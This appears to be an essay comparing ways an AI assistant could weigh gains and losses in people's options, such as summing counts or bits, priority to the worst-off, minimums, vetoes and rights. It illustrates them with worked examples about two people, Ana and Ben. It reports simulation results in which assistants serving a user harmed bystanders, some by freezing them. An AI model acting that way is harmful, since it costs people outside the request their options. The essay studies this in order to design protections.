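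| Rule | (8, 2) or (5, 4) | (16, 2) or (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum the counts | (8, 2), by 10 to 9 | (16, 2), by 18 to 10 |
| Sum the bits | (5, 4), by 4.32 to 4 | (16, 2), by 5 to 4.64 |
| Heitzig and Potham's rule with ξ = 1 | (5, 4), by 1.15 to 0.68 | (5, 5), by 1.32 to 0.83 |
| At least three options each, then sum the counts | (5, 4) | (5, 5) |
| Put the user first | (8, 2) | (16, 2) |
| Forbid any loss to the bystander | Depends on what Ben has now | Depends on what Ben has now |

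### What each way of adding assumes

The best argument for summing counts is that options are insurance against lacking the one you turn out to need. Suppose Ana and Ben will each need one particular way to travel, which is equally likely to be any of 100. If Ana has 8 options and Ben has 2, the expected number of people who can travel as they need is 0.10. With 5 and 4, it is 0.09. If it doesn't matter which of them can't travel, (8, 2) is better. But the argument assumes that Ana's eighth option is as likely to be useful as Ben's third, which is doubtful if people find the most useful options first.

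Summing bits gives the same ranking as multiplying the counts. The product is the number of combined plans open to the two of them, which is 16 with (8, 2) and 20 with (5, 4). Doubling someone's options adds one bit, whether she goes from 2 to 4 or from 8 to 16. Joint empowerment works this way when outcomes are certain. The sum ignores how evenly bits are divided, so (4, 4), (8, 2) and (16, 1) all total 4 bits, even though Ben has no choice in the last. It does favor more equal counts when the total number of options is fixed, ranking (4, 4) above (7, 1), which both total 8 options.

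Heitzig and Potham's rule gives priority to whoever has the fewest options. With ξ = 1, it adds up 1/n across people, where n is each person's number of options, and ranks a lower sum as better. The sum is 0.625 for (8, 2) and 0.45 for (5, 4), so the rule favors (5, 4). The argument for this priority is that going from two options to one leaves a person with no choice, while going from 16 to 15 changes very little.

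Pattanaik and Xu's theorem can't be used to choose between these rules, because it ranks menus without giving how much better one is than another. The functions n, log₂ n and −1/n all fit its ranking and differ only in the trade-offs they imply between people.

A single case shows how large the disagreement is. Ben has four options and would lose one, while Ana has eight. How many options would Ana have to gain to make up for Ben's loss?

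| Rule | Options Ana must gain |
|---|---|
| Sum the counts | 1 |
| Sum the bits | 3 |
| Heitzig and Potham's rule, ξ = 1 | 16 |
| Heitzig and Potham's rule, ξ = 3 | No number is enough |

The rule is less demanding when people have many options. Heitzig and Potham (2025) calculate that, with ξ = 1 and large sets, two new options for one person can make up for another person's loss of one if both started with the same number. If the person gaining options started with twice as many as the person losing one, they would need to gain five.

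### Protecting the last bit

Someone who loses one of her two options loses her last bit of power. Heitzig and Potham prove in 2026 that if k other people have one bit each, no gains to them can make up for this loss as long as

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

The proof starts with k + 1 people who each contribute 2^(−ξ) to the sum that the rule minimizes. After the change, the person who lost her last bit contributes 1 on her own. If k + 1 is at most 2^ξ, the sum was at most 1 before the change and is above 1 after it, however much the others gained.

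With ξ = 1, the bound protects Ben against the gains of one other person, and with ξ = 3, against the gains of seven. Adding one more person weakens this protection abruptly. When ξ = 1, the gains of two others who each go from two options to four exactly balance his loss, and when ξ = 3, the same gains for eight others do.

The same algebra applies to people who start with more power. If each has b bits, no gains are enough when k ≤ (1 − 2^(−ξ)) × 2^(ξb).

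| What each of the others has now | Most people whose gains can never be enough, ξ = 1 | The same, ξ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 1 | 7 |
| 4 options | 2 | 56 |
| 16 options | 8 | 3,584 |

With ξ = 3, this looks like paralysis. A town could not close the footpath that gives Ben the second of his two routes to work, even if closing it gave any number of extra options to 3,584 people who already have 16 each. With ξ = 1, the gains of nine such people could outweigh Ben's loss, but only if each went from 16 options to at least 144.

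The protection is weak when many other people also have few options. If a thousand others have two options each and ξ = 1, a gain of about 0.0014 bits for each of them balances the loss of Ben's last bit. Even at ξ = 3, a gain of about 0.0034 bits each is enough.

The bound also applies only to losses that are certain to happen. If the formula's other parameters for time and uncertainty equal 1, and Ana is certain to go from two options to four, the rule accepts up to a 1 in 2 chance that Ben loses his last bit when ξ = 1, and up to a 1 in 8 chance when ξ = 3.

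Heitzig and Potham grant that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights. But the protection it gives a person depends on how many other people stand to gain, which is odd for a right. For a household or a small team, ξ = 1 is a reasonable compromise. A designer who thinks that nobody should ever lose their last alternative would do better to forbid that loss directly than to raise ξ, which also blocks many smaller and more defensible trade-offs.

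### Dividing a budget

When the assistant has something to share out, such as money, Heitzig and Potham's rule divides it equally if each extra pound adds no more bits than the one before. It still does so if later pounds add somewhat more, provided that the penalty 2^(−ξ × bits) falls more and more slowly as a person's share grows. Heitzig and Potham think a constant number of bits per pound is plausible when people use the money to pay others to make independent choices on their behalf.

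For example, suppose the assistant has four vouchers, each of which doubles the holder's options, and Ana and Ben start with one option each.

| Vouchers | Options | Sum of counts | Sum of bits | Sum of 1/n (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 1 | 8, 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 4 and 0 | 16, 1 | 17 | 4 | 1.06 |

An assistant that maximises the total number of options people have gives everything to one person. If it adds up each person's options in bits instead, it has no preference between ways of splitting things. It favours an equal split only if it gives priority to the person with the fewest options.

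The rule doesn't favour an equal split when each person's share would be too small to be useful. Suppose Ana and Ben can each travel only by train, and the assistant has £40 a week to spend on them, the price of one hire car. Giving them £20 each leaves both with one option, so the sum is 2. Giving all £40 to either of them lowers the sum to 1.5. The rule therefore recommends hiring one car, but it treats people anonymously, so it doesn't determine who should get the car.

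### Who has a complaint over two weeks

With £80 over two weeks, the assistant could let Ana and Ben take turns with the car, give it to Ana both weeks, or save the first week's money and hire two cars in the second. How these plans compare depends on the order of aggregation.

Heitzig and Potham first combine people's power into a score for each week, then combine the weekly scores. In an appendix, they describe the reverse order, where they compute each person's lifetime power and then combine across people. If ξ and the parameter for steadiness over time, η, are both 1 and there is no discounting, the two orders give the same result and all three plans tie. With both parameters at 2, the two orders give different results. The last two columns give the penalty, so lower is better.

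| Plan | Options in week 1 (Ana, Ben) | Options in week 2 (Ana, Ben) | People first | Lifetimes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| Ana gets the car both weeks | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3.125 | 4.25 |
| Save, then hire two cars | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 4.25 | 3.125 |

If the assistant combines people first, Ben has no complaint when Ana gets the car both weeks, because each week still has one person with two options and one with one, and the calculation ignores which person is which. Saving scores worst because nobody has a car in the first week. If the assistant combines lifetimes first, Ben does have a complaint when Ana gets the car both weeks, and saving is as good as taking turns because both people end up with the same record.

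Heitzig and Potham prefer to combine people first because this produces a measure of humanity's present power, which they can compare between generations or with the power of AI, and gives the assistant a score to learn from at each step. They add that economists who study growth and climate change usually work in this order, while philosophers of welfare more often start with lifetimes.

Combining people first makes sense for generations, since people who live at different times can't take turns. It is a serious flaw in an assistant that serves the same few people for years, because the assistant could favour the same person every week without lowering its score. Starting with each person's lifetime avoids this but requires a weight for each person's future. Heitzig and Potham suggest that life expectancy could inform the weight, but this might make an assistant neglect what an elderly person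 will be able to do next year.

### Minimums, vetoes and loyalty to the user

A minimum for each person is simpler than a formula for trade-offs. The argument for a minimum is that people can't plan their lives without some basic set of options, while inequalities above that level matter much less. *How to Take Rights Seriously*, a paper on comparing paths of economic development, treats floors and ceilings on measurable quantities as minimal rights for every generation, and sets their levels by considering how much welfare is lost by enforcing them. A designer could use the same approach to see how much a minimum reduces the total number of options. If each person must have at least three options, choosing (5, 4) over (8, 2) reduces the total by one, while choosing (5, 5) over (16, 2) reduces it by eight.

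A minimum does not protect the options a person has above it. If the assistant otherwise puts Ana first, it could cut Ben's options from 100 to three so that she gains one.

Forbidding any loss to bystanders is stricter. The best reason for it is that Ben didn't agree to the assistant's help and gets nothing from it. With this rule, nobody has to compare Ana's gain with Ben's loss, either. If Ana and Ben now have (5, 4), the rule forbids both (8, 2) and (16, 2). But it would also stop the assistant from booking the last table in a restaurant.

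A veto also needs a baseline against which to measure a person's loss. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) compares a bystander's empowerment under a trained assistant with what it would be if the assistant acted at random. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner, and the assistant could move it but doesn't. The paper counts this as disempowerment, although the bystander is no worse off than with an assistant that does nothing. A veto that used inaction as its baseline would therefore let the assistant leave people trapped. If the baseline were random behaviour, the assistant would have to free them whenever acting at random would probably have done so.

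An assistant has reason to put its user first, because Ana asked for the help, the assistant knows most about her, and Ben may have an assistant of his own. We accept similar partiality from lawyers, within limits set by law. But simulated assistants with no such limits often harm bystanders. Yang and colleagues generated 400 random grid layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities. When it instead pursued the goal it inferred the user had, the range was 49% to 96%, with the highest figure for assistants that could freeze the bystander. The percentages don't carry over to homes or hospitals, because every layout starts with the user hemmed in, but the harm isn't confined to a few hand-built layouts.

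A designer could also compromise by giving Ben's bits a lower weight than Ana's. If Ben's weight were below about 0.68 times Ana's, an assistant that sums bits would switch from (5, 4) to (8, 2). Yang and colleagues used equal weights for joint empowerment, which reduced the user's reward somewhat, and they note there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

### A limit on the total

Heitzig and Potham propose another way to combine loyalty with protection. The assistant would help its current user in the ordinary way, but only through actions that are not expected to reduce aggregate human power in the long run. An action is permissible if

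expected value of 2^(−L) ≤ 2^(−ηP) / (1 − γᵣ)

Here P is everyone's aggregate power now, L is long-term power after the action, and γᵣ is the assistant's discount factor. The right-hand side is what the total penalty would be if today's aggregate power lasted forever.

This lets the assistant follow Ana's instructions without weighing every errand against Ben's interests. But it protects only the aggregate, so Ben can still lose options. If they have four options each and ξ = 1, the sum of 1/n is 0.5. Giving Ana two more and taking one from Ben leaves the sum at 0.5, so the assistant may do it. It may not reduce Ben to two, however many Ana gains, because his term alone would then be 0.5 and hers would push the sum higher.

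The condition can also allow the assistant to harm someone when people are gaining options from another source. Suppose Ana and Ben have four options each, and a new railway is about to give them both two more. Because the condition compares outcomes with today's level of (4, 4), the assistant could take three of Ben's six options, give Ana nothing, and still meet it, since (6, 3) also has a sum of 0.5. Comparing each action with what would happen if the assistant did nothing would prevent this. It would also help when everyone's prospects are getting worse whatever the assistant does and no action meets the condition.

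### Rights over particular decisions

All the rules so far let an assistant make up for removing one option by adding another. It could cancel Ben's train, find him a second bus, and leave his score unchanged. A right, by contrast, protects a particular decision.

Economists have disagreed about how to define such a right. Amartya Sen defines it in terms of preferences. If two states of society differ only in something personal to Ben, and he prefers one of them, then society should not choose the other when his preferred state is available. A paper by Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura, reprinted in Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), tests this definition on two men choosing shirts. Each owns a white shirt and a blue one. One man wants to match the other, who wants to be different, and neither knows what the other will wear. Whatever they put on, one of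 them will wish he had picked his other shirt. If each man has a right over his own shirt, whatever the other wears, then one man's right is always violated under Sen's definition, even though both wore the shirts they chose.

Suzumura and his co-authors conclude that the right is the freedom to pick one's own shirt, whatever the outcome. A game form can represent this right because it leaves out preferences. This kind of right limits what an assistant may do. The assistant must leave Ben's decision to Ben, and it doesn't have to predict what he would like.

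Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996), in *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation*, add that people may care about how a decision is made as well as its result. In their framework, individuals rank pairs of an outcome and a mechanism for reaching it. If the blue car moves to Ana's hire firm, every sum is the same whether Ben agreed to the move or the assistant arranged it without his knowledge, but Ben could rank the two cases very differently.

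Rights have a drawback too, as Sen showed, because they can conflict with the Pareto principle, which rules out an outcome if everyone prefers another available one. In his example, a prude and a lascivious man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, and the other man would rather read it than leave it unread, so if each decides for himself, the lascivious man reads it. Yet both would prefer that the prude read it. The prude wants to keep it from the lascivious man, who enjoys the thought of the prude reading it.

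An assistant that enforced rights without exception would block that arrangement. One reply is to let people trade their rights, but Suzumura objects that this would be paternalistic, because it would let one man decide what another reads. The objection is much weaker when the right is to a hire car. If Ben wants to give up his claim to the blue car for £20, the assistant has no good reason to stop him, as long as it did not manipulate him into agreeing.

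### What would help settle the choice

Researchers could describe Ana's eight options and Ben's four to a large sample of people and ask how many new options for Ana would justify taking one from Ben. Answers near 1, 3 or 16 would each point to a different rule, as would the answer that no number is enough. The survey should name the options, since people may feel differently about trains than about restaurants. It should also ask some participants to imagine being Ana or Ben without knowing which.

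Evidence about actual losses would also help. When a bus route closes, researchers could compare missed appointments and lost jobs among passengers who have one other way to travel and those who have several. If each halving of people's options did about the same damage, that would support summing bits. If nearly all the damage fell on people left with one option or none, that would support priority to the weakest or a guaranteed minimum.

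To find out whether a rule protects people or just stops the assistant from doing much, developers could run all the rules in the same simulated homes and offices. They would need to record who loses options under each rule, how many each person loses, and how often the rule blocks an action that everyone affected would have accepted.

How much extra weight a user deserves depends partly on what she and the people around her have agreed to, so none of this would determine it. In a shared home or a hospital ward, they could decide the weight before the assistant starts work.
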